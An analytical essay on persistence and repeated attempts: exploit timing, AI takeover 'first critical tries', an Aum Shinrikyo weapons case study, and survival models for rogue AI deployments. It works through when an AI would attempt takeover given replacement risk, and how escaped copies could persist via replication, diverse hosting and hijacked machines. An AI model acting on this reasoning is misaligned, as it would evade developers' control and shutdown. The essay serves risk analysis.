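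The government knows what is at stake this year but not in later years, so it sets a threshold and acts only when the stakes reach it. Let a be the chance that they do so in a given year, G the average gain when they do, and w the value today of a dollar received next year. The opening is then worth

V = aG / (1 − wP + aw(P − S)).

In their main example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and w is 0.9. An opening that never closes by itself but has a 50% chance of surviving each use is worth 7.7 to a government that uses it only when the stakes are at least 4, and 6.4 to one that uses it every year. But if an unused opening has a 10% chance of lasting the year, the government does best to use it at once, whatever the stakes.

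Waiting is therefore most worthwhile when rare occasions matter far more than ordinary ones. A criminal who sells stolen card details gains about the same every year, so has no reason to wait. A year without attacks is weak evidence that no government has a way in, because a government with a good one may be saving it. If AI helps defenders find flaws faster, an unused way in is less likely to keep working, which gives governments a reason to act sooner.

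Axelrod and Iliev think the model fits Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Its makers had reason to hurry because it relied on four previously unknown flaws, any of which someone might have fixed. It then avoided detection for 17 months. But Axelrod and Iliev chose the case after the event, so it is more an illustration of the model than a test.

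### An opponent who learns

Many opponents improve gradually instead of closing every opening after one failure. Suppose an agent's success rate starts at 1% and falls by a tenth after each failure, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of at least one success cannot exceed the sum of the success rates of all the attempts, which is

1% + 0.9% + 0.81% + … = 1% / 0.1 = 10%.

The agent's exact chance of ever succeeding is 9.5%, even with unlimited attempts, and the first ten attempts contribute 6.3 percentage points of that. If its opponent learned nothing, a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. In general, if the success rate starts at p and falls by a fraction f of its current value after each failure, the chance of ever succeeding stays below p/f. Learning at this pace protects people about as well as a 10% chance of stopping the agent after each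 failure.

The agent may learn too. Suppose the opponent's improvements still cut the agent's success rate by a tenth after each failure, but the agent's learning then raises it by a fixed percentage.

| Increase from the agent's learning | Net change per failure | Chance of success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10% | 6.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 5% | −5.5% | 7.6% | 17% | 17% |
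| 10% | −1% | 9.2% | 47% | 63% |
| 20% | +8% | 14% | 100% | 100% |

The agent's learning cancels the opponent's when it adds about 11% per failure. If the agent learns more slowly than that, its overall chance of success has a ceiling, however many attempts it makes. If it learns at least that fast, it eventually succeeds as long as it can keep trying. Which side learns faster makes little difference over ten attempts but decides the outcome over a hundred. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* similarly treats the contest between deceptive AI systems and their overseers as a race that depends on how each side's abilities grow.

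Neither the defender nor the agent automatically learns from an attempt. Axelrod and Iliev note that Chinese cyber espionage continued even though targets often discovered it, because many of them had not installed fixes for known flaws. The agent needs a signal that shows why it failed. If all the attempts start at once, neither side can learn from one before the next.

### First critical tries

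Writing about AI safety usually treats humanity as the side with only one chance. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues that people must succeed at alignment, the task of making AI systems want what their developers intend, on the "first critical try". In his view, a sufficiently powerful system with the wrong aims would kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake.

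In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) tries to make the idea precise by tying it to the first time an AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that it would succeed if it tried to kill or disempower all humans. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AI chooses to do, because it is no longer too weak to succeed. People may not know that this point has come.

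Having only one try does not make failure likely. Carlsmith points out that a sip of bottled water is also a critical try, since a deadly poison would leave the drinker no chance to learn from the mistake, but it is very rarely poisonous. People can also learn from failures that do not kill everyone, such as an AI caught trying to take over. And they sometimes succeed the first time because they have practised in similar but safer conditions, as with the moon landing. The main question is whether weaker AI systems resemble powerful ones closely enough for practice on them to help.

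Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AI systems could take control.

| Type of advantage | What it would take | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent acts alone | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any one agent |
| Coordination | Several agents work together | Prevent coordination, and rely less on AI to restrain other AI |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Difficult, because stopping communication is not enough |
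| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a longer period, without coordinating | Correct each case before the next |

There may be no exact moment when an advantage becomes decisive, because, as Carlsmith notes, an attempt succeeds with some probability. Suppose four successive models would have a 1%, 10%, 50% and 90% chance of taking over if they tried. If every model tries, people have a 99% chance of seeing a failure before any success. If each model tries only when its chance is above 80%, the first attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding. How much practice people get at dealing with attempts therefore depends on whether weaker models try.

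A bid for control would be a first try for the AI as well. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares humanity's position with that of France in 1940. France had spent years building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts based on the lessons of the First World War. Germany came through the Ardennes forest, which French planners had expected to delay an army for at least three days, and France had no chance to rebuild its defences. A reader replied in a comment that the attacker and the defender both have only one try in a war, and that Germany's attack succeeded.

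An AI in Germany's position would have to predict how governments, security teams and other AI systems would respond to something that has never happened. It could not practise against them without revealing its aim. To have an 80% chance of completing a plan with ten untested stages, it would need about a 98% chance of success at each. An agent can often overcome compounding errors by starting again, but they are a serious obstacle when it cannot. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* adds that some plans would require physical research and help from leading laboratories run by people, however intelligent the AI is. That work would give people several chances to notice the plan.

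The AI could still choose when to act, an advantage its opponents would lack. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an AI that turns against people only once it judges that it has enough power to overcome their resistance. Neither side would have had practice, which makes the outcome less predictable but does not by itself favour the defenders.

### Practice, other agents and misread failures

An agent might get around the lack of a second chance by rehearsing. If the target is a program it can copy exactly, it can fail many times on the copy before acting on the real one. But a rehearsal can reveal only the problems that the copy reproduces. In 1993, NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The likely cause was fuel and oxidiser vapour that had leaked and built up over 11 months in zero gravity. Yudkowsky argues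 that tests on Earth could not have faithfully reproduced those conditions.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of its rehearsals, but there is a 50% chance that the simulation leaves out something that would defeat the plan. The agent's chance of succeeding in the real attempt is then about 48%, and more rehearsals of the same kind will not reveal what the simulation lacks. For example, an agent that rehearses on a simulated company network with no active defenders cannot learn how a security team would respond.

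Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning against developers who hope to learn from weaker models. He compares this to lending people ten dollars, which does not show whether they can be trusted with a billion. A critic in the comments replied that work with weaker systems could still change the risk substantially, and that the dispute is about how much. That seems right. The space probe and the Maginot Line cannot settle the dispute, because they are only examples of preparation that failed, and preparation has also worked, as it did for the moon landing.

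Another way around the limit is for other agents to try. Suppose 20 agents from different developers each get one attempt with a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. But if the first failure leads every developer to tighten its controls, cutting the remaining agents' chances to 0.5% each, the overall chance falls to 14%.

Which figure is closer depends on the timing of the attempts. Carlsmith observes that people are more likely to regain control between two escapes if they are six months apart than if they are a few days apart. One agent's attempt may also prompt other agents to try. They might expect it to weaken people's defences, hope for a share of the gains, or fear that they will be worse off if people catch the first agent and respond. Copies of the same model are particularly likely to share its aims, while models from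 companies with different training methods are more likely to have different aims.

People may also fail to recognise an attempt for what it was. Gwern, a writer on AI, argues that calling an event a "warning shot" is already an interpretation. A comment in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes Gwern's remark that one person's warning shot is another's "easily patched minor bug". *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar case from past events, including a test in which an OpenAI model tried to overwrite its successor.

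A developer who mistakes an attempt for an ordinary fault may still fix the weakness involved, but the agent keeps its aim and can look for another. The mistake also means that people learn more slowly how to stop the agent. In the example where the success rate starts at 1% and falls by a tenth after each failure, suppose that people recognise only one failure in five and learn nothing from the rest. The agent's chance of ever succeeding rises from 9.5% to 39%. But most faults are ordinary, and investigating every one as an attack would leave less time for the few that are.

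### When a low success bar applies

An agent with a low success rate can still be dangerous if it can try many separate targets, or make its attempts before anyone responds. It can also be dangerous against a single opponent who learns no faster than it does, provided that failures do it little harm. Searching thousands of companies for one with weak defences is often such a case. Trying to gain lasting control over people is not, because a failed attempt would probably expose the agent's aim and make it lose its position.

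For an attempt of that kind, a cautious agent compares acting now with waiting. Let p be its chance of success today, p′ its chance later, and r the risk that people replace or retrain it in the meantime. If failing and being replaced are equally bad for it, it does better to act now only if

p > (1 − r)p′.

Suppose an agent can make only one attempt, which has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance in a year. If the risk of being replaced before then is 30%, waiting gives the agent a 42% chance overall, so it waits. If the risk is 90%, waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so it acts now if it prefers a 10% chance of success to cooperating. An agent that expects its developer to replace it soon may therefore accept odds that it would refuse if it expected to stay in use.

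In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith adds other considerations: how much the AI wants the power, how satisfied it is with the alternative, how bad failure would be, and whether it objects to what it would have to do. An agent that has a good alternative, has much to lose from failure and can wait has reason to make a single attempt only if it is likely to work. Developers can influence all of these factors, for instance by making cooperation more attractive.

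This restraint depends on the agent judging its chances accurately. An agent as overconfident about a bid for control as GPT-5.2-Codex was about its software repairs could believe its chance of success had passed a 70% threshold when it was really about one in three. Among many agents, the first to act may be the one that most overestimates its chances. If each of 100 agents independently has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding that it is likely enough to succeed, there is an 87% chance that at least one acts.

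Such premature attempts would often fail, and might give people practice that they would not get from cautious agents. But a developer cannot assume that an agent will hold back because its chances are poor. When only one attempt is possible, the success bar is the highest overall chance of success that the developer would tolerate. For a permanent loss of control, that would be far below the 80% chance that a cautious agent might require before acting. If there is a 5% chance that some confused agent will make an attempt with a 10% chance of success, the risk is 0.5%.

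## Aum Shinrikyo's failed weapons attempts

Between 1990 and 1995, the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo tried dozens of times to kill people with biological and chemical weapons. Most attempts harmed nobody, and many went unnoticed. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people by the most common count. Few other groups have left such a full record of repeated failed attempts to cause mass deaths.

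Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give the fullest account in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. They interviewed and wrote to former members, several of them on death row. These sources had imperfect memories and their own points of view, prison interviews lasted an hour at most, and the head of the biological programme declined to take part. The second edition corrected the first on how far the chemical programme had progressed. According to *Anthrax revisited*, a 2023 review, only part of the evidence is public.

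### The group and its aims

Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga school in 1984. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that it had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) gives outside estimates of 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, most in Russia, though the Japanese government had not confirmed such figures. Very few members knew about the weapons. Bleek counts roughly a dozen leaders who carried out crimes personally, while ordinary members often helped without knowing it.

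Aum Shinrikyo's violence began with the cover-up of an accidental death. In September 1988 a member drowned during a ritual, and the leaders secretly burned the body. The next year they killed a member who knew about the death and wanted to leave. In November 1989 they killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament. Asahara received 1,783 votes out of about half a million, concluded that the public was not worth saving, and ordered the group to obtain a biological weapon.

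Asahara's aims grew to match his prophecies of the end of the world. Members testified at their trials that they had hoped an anthrax epidemic would set off a world war and leave him ruling the world.

### Five years of attempts

The sequence of events below comes mainly from Danzig and colleagues' chronology. The dates of the police work come from *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of Takashi Kakimi's 2025 book. Kakimi was the senior police official who oversaw the investigation.

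| Date | Event | Result, and who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| March–July 1990 | 20 to 40 releases of what the group believed was botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison | No known harm; nobody noticed |
| October 1990 | Police arrest three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase | The group fears a raid and removes all traces of its weapons work, which police know nothing about |
| June–July 1993 | Release of anthrax bacteria in Kameido, a district of Tokyo | No known human cases; neighbours complain of a smell |
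| July–August 1993 | Probably 10 to 20 more anthrax releases in Tokyo | No known harm |
| November 1993–May 1994 | Three sarin attacks on two opponents | Both survive; one attacker is badly poisoned |
| 27 June 1994 | Sarin attack on judges' housing in the city of Matsumoto | The judges survive, but eight other people die; police suspect a local resident |
| September 1994–January 1995 | Attacks on individual opponents with other chemicals | One death and at least two injuries |
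| 16 November 1994 | A police laboratory confirms sarin residue in soil near the group's main compound | Police begin to discuss a raid but set no date |
| 1 January 1995 | Newspapers report the residue | The group destroys its stocks |
| 15 March 1995 | Botulinum attempt at a Tokyo subway station | No known harm |
| 20 March 1995 | Sarin attack on the Tokyo subway | 13 deaths; thousands seek treatment |
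| 22 March 1995 | Police raid the group's buildings across Japan | Hundreds of arrests follow |
| April–May 1995 | Members still at large try another chemical | Four injuries |

Counts of the subway victims vary. In their case against Asahara, prosecutors at first gave 11 dead and 3,796 injured, and later totals rose to 13 dead and 6,252 injured. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, gives 12 dead and just under 3,800 injured, nearly 1,000 of whom needed hospital care. The review of Kakimi's book gives 14 dead. Danzig and colleagues warn that the higher injury figure mostly counts people who sought compensation, and think only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm. For Matsumoto, the US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2020* gives seven dead and about 500 injured, while Danzig and colleagues give 200 injured and eight dead, the eighth of whom died in 2008.

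It is even harder to say how often the group succeeded, because the count depends on what qualifies as success. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor and a participant in the attacks, listed 12 chemical attacks for Danzig and colleagues. Three of them killed someone. If success requires killing the intended victim, the Matsumoto attack failed, because the judges it targeted survived. No attack caused the catastrophe that Asahara wanted. Danzig and colleagues describe the smaller chemical attacks as consistent failures, although their chronology includes a man who died in one of them.

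The biological attempts are even harder to count. Nakagawa pointed out that one could count the 1990 releases as 20 to 40 attacks, as a single series, or, because the liquid was not poisonous, as no attack at all.

### Why failure did not end the programme

For most of the five years, a failed attempt did the group almost no harm. Nobody outside the group knew about the 1990 releases. Asahara had meanwhile told members to come to a seminar on a remote island to escape a coming disaster. The attack failed and no disaster came, but about 1,000 people attended the seminar, and many of them left their ordinary lives to join the group full time.

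*Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) describes how five Kameido residents complained of a foul smell on 29 June. Officials registered 41 complaints the next day and 118 on 1 July. They asked to inspect Aum Shinrikyo's building, but members refused. On 2 July Asahara agreed to the residents' demands that the group stop and leave. When officials got inside two weeks later, the equipment was gone.

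Those officials had collected fluid from the outside of the building and refrigerated it. Nobody tested it for bacteria until late 1999, more than six years later. It contained a strain of anthrax that vets use as a vaccine and that is generally harmless to healthy people. In 1999, Takahashi and colleagues telephoned doctors at 39 local clinics and hospitals, and none remembered a case of anthrax or an unexplained serious lung illness among residents. A survey that late could have missed mild illness, but doctors would probably have remembered anything like the epidemic the group wanted.

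The authorities had recorded an attack without understanding it. They treated it as a nuisance, and the group moved the work to the countryside.

Legal recognition also helped Aum. Tokyo's government at first refused to recognise it as a religious corporation because parents had complained about losing their children to the group. Members protested, confronted officials and threatened to sue, and in August 1989 the government agreed to recognise the group. This brought Aum tax advantages and some protection from state interference. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the group's crimes went back almost to that date.

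Police had several chances to connect those crimes. An Aum badge was found in the Sakamoto family's home after they disappeared, yet detectives took 16 days to visit the group. After the Matsumoto attack, local police focused on a resident who had weedkiller at home. By August 1994 they had learned that the attack had injured a judge hearing a case about Aum, and that a company linked to the group had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin.

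Even the laboratory result of 16 November did not lead to a raid, and the subway attack came 124 days later. Japan had no law against making poison gas, so investigators needed a warrant for a different crime. Only three regional forces had jurisdiction, and Tokyo's, whose detectives the national police wanted to use, was not one of them. Senior officers also feared for the lives of their men and needed protective clothing from the military. In February 1995 cult members kidnapped a man in Tokyo, who died, and police finally set a date for a raid. In The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025), Kakimi takes responsibility for the "indecision".

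Aum also had enough money to survive a failure that would have ended most groups. The United Nations later estimated that Aum's chemical weapons factory cost $30 million, including the equipment. About 100 members worked on the factory, but it never produced the weapon it was built to make. Aum also spent about $7 million on the 1990 election.

Aum's leaders did not punish failure. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, owed his high rank to his religious standing and fundraising, and he kept both the rank and the programme through years without a result. Accidents did not discourage the group either. When Asahara finally lost faith in biological weapons, he kept the same aim and turned to chemical ones. He had decided that American warnings about biological weapons were a trick to make terrorists waste their time.

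### Why persistence did not make the group reliable

Aum's biological programme hardly improved over dozens of failures, and the main reason seems to be that its members could not tell why they had failed. Endo blamed the equipment, while others suspected that the bacteria were harmless. Danzig and colleagues could not settle the question 15 years later, even with the help of people who had been there.

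Bleek calls the failure "over determined", meaning that several faults were each enough to prevent harm. That makes learning from results very slow. If a plan has four faults and any one of them ruins it, someone who repairs three still sees no effect. If they can judge only by the final result, they may have to try up to 16 combinations of repairs to find the one that works, whereas checking each part separately would require only four repairs. Feedback on each step is therefore most valuable to people who have several problems at once, as Aum did.

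The group also ignored signs that its weapons did not work, and made more without first investigating. In 1990, one member fell into a tank of the supposed poison and nearly drowned, but did not fall ill. Members who accidentally breathed in the anthrax product did not fall ill either, and some of them began to doubt that it worked.

Because Aum worked in secret, it could not advertise for specialists as a company or government can. It had to choose from members it already trusted, so a man trained in virology ran a programme that used bacteria. It also could not ask an independent expert what was going wrong. Danzig and colleagues expect other secret groups to face the same choice between avoiding discovery and getting skilled help.

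Aum's hierarchy contributed to its failures because senior members overruled technical objections from their juniors. Masami Tsuchiya, the group's most capable chemist, was a junior figure. He told Danzig and colleagues that he was severely scolded for objecting to an inferior method and then had to use it. Before an attack in December 1993, a member warned that the vehicle would catch fire. His superior, Hideo Murai, overruled him, and the vehicle caught fire.

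Aum lost much of the remaining time to haste and changes of direction. Asahara demanded attacks at short notice, and the leaders moved to large quantities before they knew small ones worked. They gave up on botulinum toxin in 1990, took up anthrax in 1992, added chemical weapons in 1993 and then went back to botulinum. They also looked for uranium in Australia and studied a supposed earthquake machine. Nakagawa attributed the changes to Asahara's moods. Danzig and colleagues note that switching from one disease organism to another practically restarts a programme, so experience from earlier attempts was of little use.

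The members of the chemical programme learned faster. They could test their product much more quickly than Endo could test his, and when their vehicle caught fire, there was little doubt about what had gone wrong. They replaced it with a better one, which they used at Matsumoto six months later. The two programmes shared a leader, a budget and a culture, so the difference in feedback is a plausible part of the explanation. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Tsuchiya was also far better trained for his task than Endo was for his.

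### Did persistence pay?

Danzig and colleagues consider the group impressively persistent despite its strange beliefs and countless mistakes, and they warn that its failures should not have reassured anyone. Fox News reports that Danzig compared the danger to Russian roulette, in which a player may fire many blanks. Bleek likewise thinks that failed attacks may be a sign of later, more successful ones, and that the absence of consequences emboldened the group.

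Rosenau (2001) draws the opposite lesson in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*. The group was rich and highly motivated but could not make a biological weapon capable of mass killing, and Rosenau infers that this is much harder than many people had claimed.

Aum Shinrikyo's chemical attempts resemble Russian roulette. Three sarin attacks failed before the fourth killed eight people and the fifth killed 13. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin before each pull, six pulls of the trigger give a 67% chance of firing it. The biological attempts were more like pulling the trigger of an empty gun, where the chance stays at zero however many times the attempt is repeated.

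The biological failures are also less reassuring than their number suggests. If the attempts were independent, 30 straight failures would suggest a success rate below about 10%. But if every release in a series used the same harmless product, the group effectively made about three attempts: botulinum in 1990, anthrax in 1993, and botulinum again from late 1993. Three failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 63%. Rosenau's conclusion is probably still correct, but the evidence for it is the number of separate faults investigators found, not the number of releases.

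The group's chemical attacks killed about 22 people in all, a terrible number but far short of the war it wanted to start. It might have killed many more. Danzig and colleagues believe the subway attack would have been deadlier if the group had not destroyed its stocks in January, which left it with a weaker, hastily made product. Nakagawa thought the group would have achieved mass production within a few years.

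Outside pressure hindered the group even when it did not stop it. The arrests of 1990 were unrelated to weapons, but they interrupted the weapons work for more than a year, partly because the leaders doing that work were busy with lawsuits. The group lost its stocks because of newspaper reports in January 1995. Such interruptions reduce both the number of attempts a group can make before it is stopped and the chance that each will succeed.

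The last interruption was more dangerous because the leaders learned that a raid was coming. They planned the subway attack on 18 March and carried it out two days later. Six members of the group were serving in the Tokyo police, and one of them may have passed on the date. The group had little to gain by waiting, like an AI agent that expects its developer to replace it. The reviewer of Kakimi's book wishes that police had raided in November, when they first had the evidence. A raid then could have surprised the leaders, but it would also have found them with more sarin.

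The raids went ahead on 22 March as planned despite the attack, and police arrested Asahara on 16 May. The Senate subcommittee counted about 400 arrests by October. Between 80% and 90% of members left, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. The attack was the group's most destructive attempt and nearly its last. A few members attempted more attacks that spring, but the weapons programmes were finished, and the group could not have used what it had learned to make a better attempt.

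### What one case can tell us

Aum is famous because it eventually killed people, so its history cannot show how often persistent groups succeed. If two groups each have a 50% chance of eventual success, one will succeed on average. The same is true of a hundred groups that each have a 1% chance. Anyone who studies only the group that succeeded will find the same determination and early failures in both cases. Distinguishing the cases requires knowing how many groups tried and gave up, and those groups are the least likely to leave a record. Nobody recognised Aum's 1990 attempts at the time, so a group that disbanded that summer might never have been counted.

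The case nevertheless became the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services and policymakers, as Reader (2012) describes in *Globally Aum*. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several American politicians and scholars predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years. The ten years passed without one. That is only weak evidence against the more alarming forecasts, because ten years without an attack are still consistent with an average of one every three or four years.

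Aum is also an imperfect model for AI agents. It made its attempts over five years, and each needed people, materials and preparation. An agent that works entirely in software could make as many in an afternoon, and would not become discouraged or distracted. When attempts take so little time and effort and each failure shows what to change, persistence should be far more effective than it was for Aum. If failures don't show what to change, a thousand copies of an agent may all repeat the same hidden fault, much as the group did in 1990.

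An agent that advised a group like Aum would change less, because the physical work would still be slow and expensive. The group might get expert criticism with less risk to its secrecy than if it recruited an outsider. But the agent could not give members laboratory experience, and a leader who ignored a warning about a fire could also ignore the agent's advice.

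## Causing one event and keeping a state going

Repeated attempts help much less with staying in operation than with causing a single event, because one failure can undo months of success. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin had to work for only one morning to kill 13 people, while AI agents running outside human control would have to avoid, every day, any mistake that would end their operation.

One way to tell a one-off event from a sustained state is to suppose that the agents vanish the day after they succeed.

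| Harm | What is left if the agents vanish | What the agents need |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen payment | The money is gone | One success |
| Leaked medical records | Strangers still have copies | One success |
| Destroyed records with no backup | The records stay lost | One success |
| Access to a ministry's email | Old messages stay stolen, but new ones are safe | One success, then success every day |
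| Agents running outside human control | Nothing is running | One success, then success every day |

Agents have to work to prolong a sustained state, but the effects of a one-off event can last without their help, and people have to work to end the harm. A bank may refund a stolen payment, but nobody can recall medical records once strangers have copied them. A company with a good backup can restore destroyed records in a day, while one without may never recover them.

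The essay *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* introduced the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and it sorts possible disasters by whether they involve one. An agent could destroy something irreplaceable during its ordinary work without a rogue deployment, so a single success would be enough. Other disasters require a rogue deployment that lasts long enough to do the damage, which could take an afternoon or several years.

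### How long an unreliable agent lasts

Suppose an agent has the same chance h every day of making an error that ends its deployment. Its chance of lasting t days is then

(1 − h)^t,

which is the constant-hazard model applied to days of operation instead of the length of a task.

| Daily chance of a fatal error | Still running after 30 days | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 2.6% | practically zero |
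| 0.1% | 97% | 69% | 2.6% |
| 0.03% | 99% | 90% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 96% | 69% |

An agent with a 99% chance of getting through each day safely has only a 2.6% chance of lasting a year. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, it needs a daily risk of about 0.03%, or one fatal error in roughly nine years. When the agent has to keep a deployment going, repetition helps the people looking for it rather than the attacker. If they have a 1% chance of finding it each day, they have a 97% chance of finding it within a year.

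How much protection this gives depends on how long the deployment has to last. With a 1% risk of being stopped each day, an agent that needs three days to copy a company's secrets has a 97% chance of finishing.

Starting many deployments can make up for the unreliability of each one, but this quickly stops working as the required time grows. If each deployment has a 2.6% chance of lasting a year and they fail independently, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of a hundred will last that long. Doubling the required time squares the chance for each deployment, so there is only about a 6% chance that at least one of the same hundred will last two years.

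Some harms don't require an agent to run without interruption. If deployments last 100 days on average and replacing a failed one takes ten days on average, a deployment will be running about 91% of the time. That is enough for sending fraudulent messages, but not for an agent trying to preserve its own memory and plans, unless it can pass them to its replacement.

Deployments may also differ in how well they hide. If half have a 2% daily risk of being found and half a 0.1% daily risk, about 35% will last a year. Applying the average risk of 1.05% to all of them would give only about 2%. Most deployments that last a year were hard to find from the start, so a low failure rate among survivors does not show that any of them became harder to find over time.

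An agent that faces a fixed daily risk of failure, however small, has zero chance of lasting forever. It has a chance only if the risk keeps falling, and falls fast enough. Suppose the risk is 1% on the first day and each day's risk is 99% of the previous day's. The daily risks then add up to 1 over all time, and the agent has about a 37% chance of never failing.

If the daily risk falls more slowly, the chance of survival still shrinks towards zero. For example, if the risk is 1% at first, half that after 100 days, a third of it after 200 days, and so on, the chance of surviving t days is 99/(99 + t). That is 21% after a year and 2.6% after ten. The declining hazard that Gus Hamilton found in METR's task data would also fall too slowly, because a Weibull survival curve with a shape of 0.6 falls towards zero too.

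An agent could lower its risk of being removed by learning to avoid mistakes, but the people searching for it learn too. For the risk to keep falling indefinitely, agents would probably have to weaken people's ability to remove them. Causing a lasting loss of control is therefore much harder than keeping a deployment running for a month.

### Whether copies remove the need for reliability

If an agent can copy itself, no single copy has to last, but the chance that any copy survives for long is still poor if lost copies are not replaced. Ten copies that each have a 1% daily risk of being stopped have a 23% chance that at least one is still running after a year, compared with 2.6% for a single agent.

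Replacing lost copies helps far more. Suppose three copies run at once, and the survivors replace any losses by the next day. The deployment then ends only if all three fail on the same day. If each copy is as likely to fail as before and failures are independent, the chance of that is one in a million per day, so the deployment has a 99.96% chance of lasting a year.

Copies can also multiply. Let b be the average number of new copies that each copy makes per month, and l the rate at which each is lost. The next thing to happen to a single copy is either a loss, with probability l/(b + l), or a new copy, with probability b/(b + l). After a new copy there are two lines, and both must die out for the deployment to end. If x is the chance that a line started by one copy eventually dies out, then

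x = l/(b + l) + (b/(b + l)) × x².

When b is greater than l, the solution is x = l/b. With n independent copies at the start, the chance that every line dies out is (l/b)^n. When b is no greater than l, every line is certain to die out.

| New copies per loss (b/l) | Dies out from one copy | From ten copies | From 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.05 | 95% | 61% | 9% |
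| 1.2 | 83% | 16% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.1% | practically zero |

At b = 1.2 and l = 1, a population that starts from a single copy will probably die out, even though it grows on average. After a year, there is an 82% chance that no copies are left, but the average number is 11 because an average of about 60 are running in the other 18% of cases. Removing even a few copies can therefore end the deployment early on, but it makes almost no difference once there are dozens.

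This model also explains how a growing population can last forever when a single agent cannot. As the copies multiply, the risk that they all fail at about the same time keeps falling, as indefinite survival requires. This depends on the copies failing independently.

### One cause that ends every copy

A common-cause shutdown is a single response or fault that ends all copies of an agent. The copies run the same model, so they may make the same mistake in the same situation. They may also make payments through the same company, or use a weakness that a single software update removes.

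If the chance of such a shutdown is 10% a month, the deployment has at most a 28% chance of lasting a year, however many copies it has. For a 90% chance of lasting a year, the monthly risk would have to be below 0.9%. In the example with three copies, adding a 0.1% daily risk of a common-cause shutdown reduces their chance of lasting a year from 99.96% to 69%.

Adding copies can make this risk worse. Suppose each copy has a 0.01% daily chance of making a mistake that exposes the whole deployment. One copy has a 96% chance of going a year without such a mistake, but there is only a 2.6% chance that a hundred copies will all do so. More copies protect the deployment against isolated losses but give investigators more chances to find it. A deployment that depends on secrecy may do best with only a few copies.

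The chance of survival rises if agents can avoid sharing a weakness. Suppose two groups of copies use different models and hosting, and each has an independent 10% chance of being shut down each month. If neither can rebuild the other, the chance that at least one lasts a year is 49%. If a surviving group can rebuild the other within a month, both must fail in the same month, and the chance rises to 89%. The 28% figure therefore holds only while a single cause can shut down every copy, and people who want to keep the chance that low have to find what all the copies share.

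If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can end every copy at once by stopping the model. No one can do this for a model that anyone can download, and no one could do it for a closed model if its weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run it, were stolen. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use agents, warns that once a self-sustaining population has spread outside, no one can enforce a shutdown across all of it. It suggests setting limits beforehand, including caps on the number of agents and on their total spending. Both caps hold down b in the mathematical model.

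*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), published after the attack on Hugging Face, also calls for what amounts to a common-cause shutdown prepared in advance. Such a shutdown would work best on agents that still depend on their developer's computers, as the agents in that attack did.

### Paying for somewhere to run

Someone has to pay for the computer a model runs on. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives rental prices of $1 to $2 an hour for hardware that runs a small capable model and $5 to $8 for a larger one. An agent with $5,000 and no income could keep one copy of the small model running for about three and a half to seven months, or one copy of the larger model for about four to six weeks. Running ten copies would use up the money ten times as fast.

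To last longer, the agents need an income, and to multiply they need a surplus. If each copy costs $1,000 a month to run and a new one costs another $1,000 to set up, then

b = (monthly income per copy − $1,000) / $1,000.

With a 1% daily risk, each copy is lost at a rate of about 0.3 a month. If a copy earns $1,500 a month, b is 0.5, and a line started by one copy has about a 40% chance of lasting indefinitely, ignoring common-cause shutdowns. If it earns $1,200, b is only 0.2 and the line will certainly die out, so a fairly small drop in income can determine whether a population grows or disappears.

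There is little evidence on whether AI agents can earn an income. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a commentary by a careers organisation that covers AI risk, testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 four days of internet access and $5,000 and told it to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in four runs. This result gives no sign of a dependable income, though four failures are consistent with up to a 53% chance of earning something in any given run, and later models may do better.

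Agents could avoid paying rent by using hijacked computers, but the owners may notice the extra load, reinstall their software or turn the machines off. The agents would then have to replace the machines as well as the copies.

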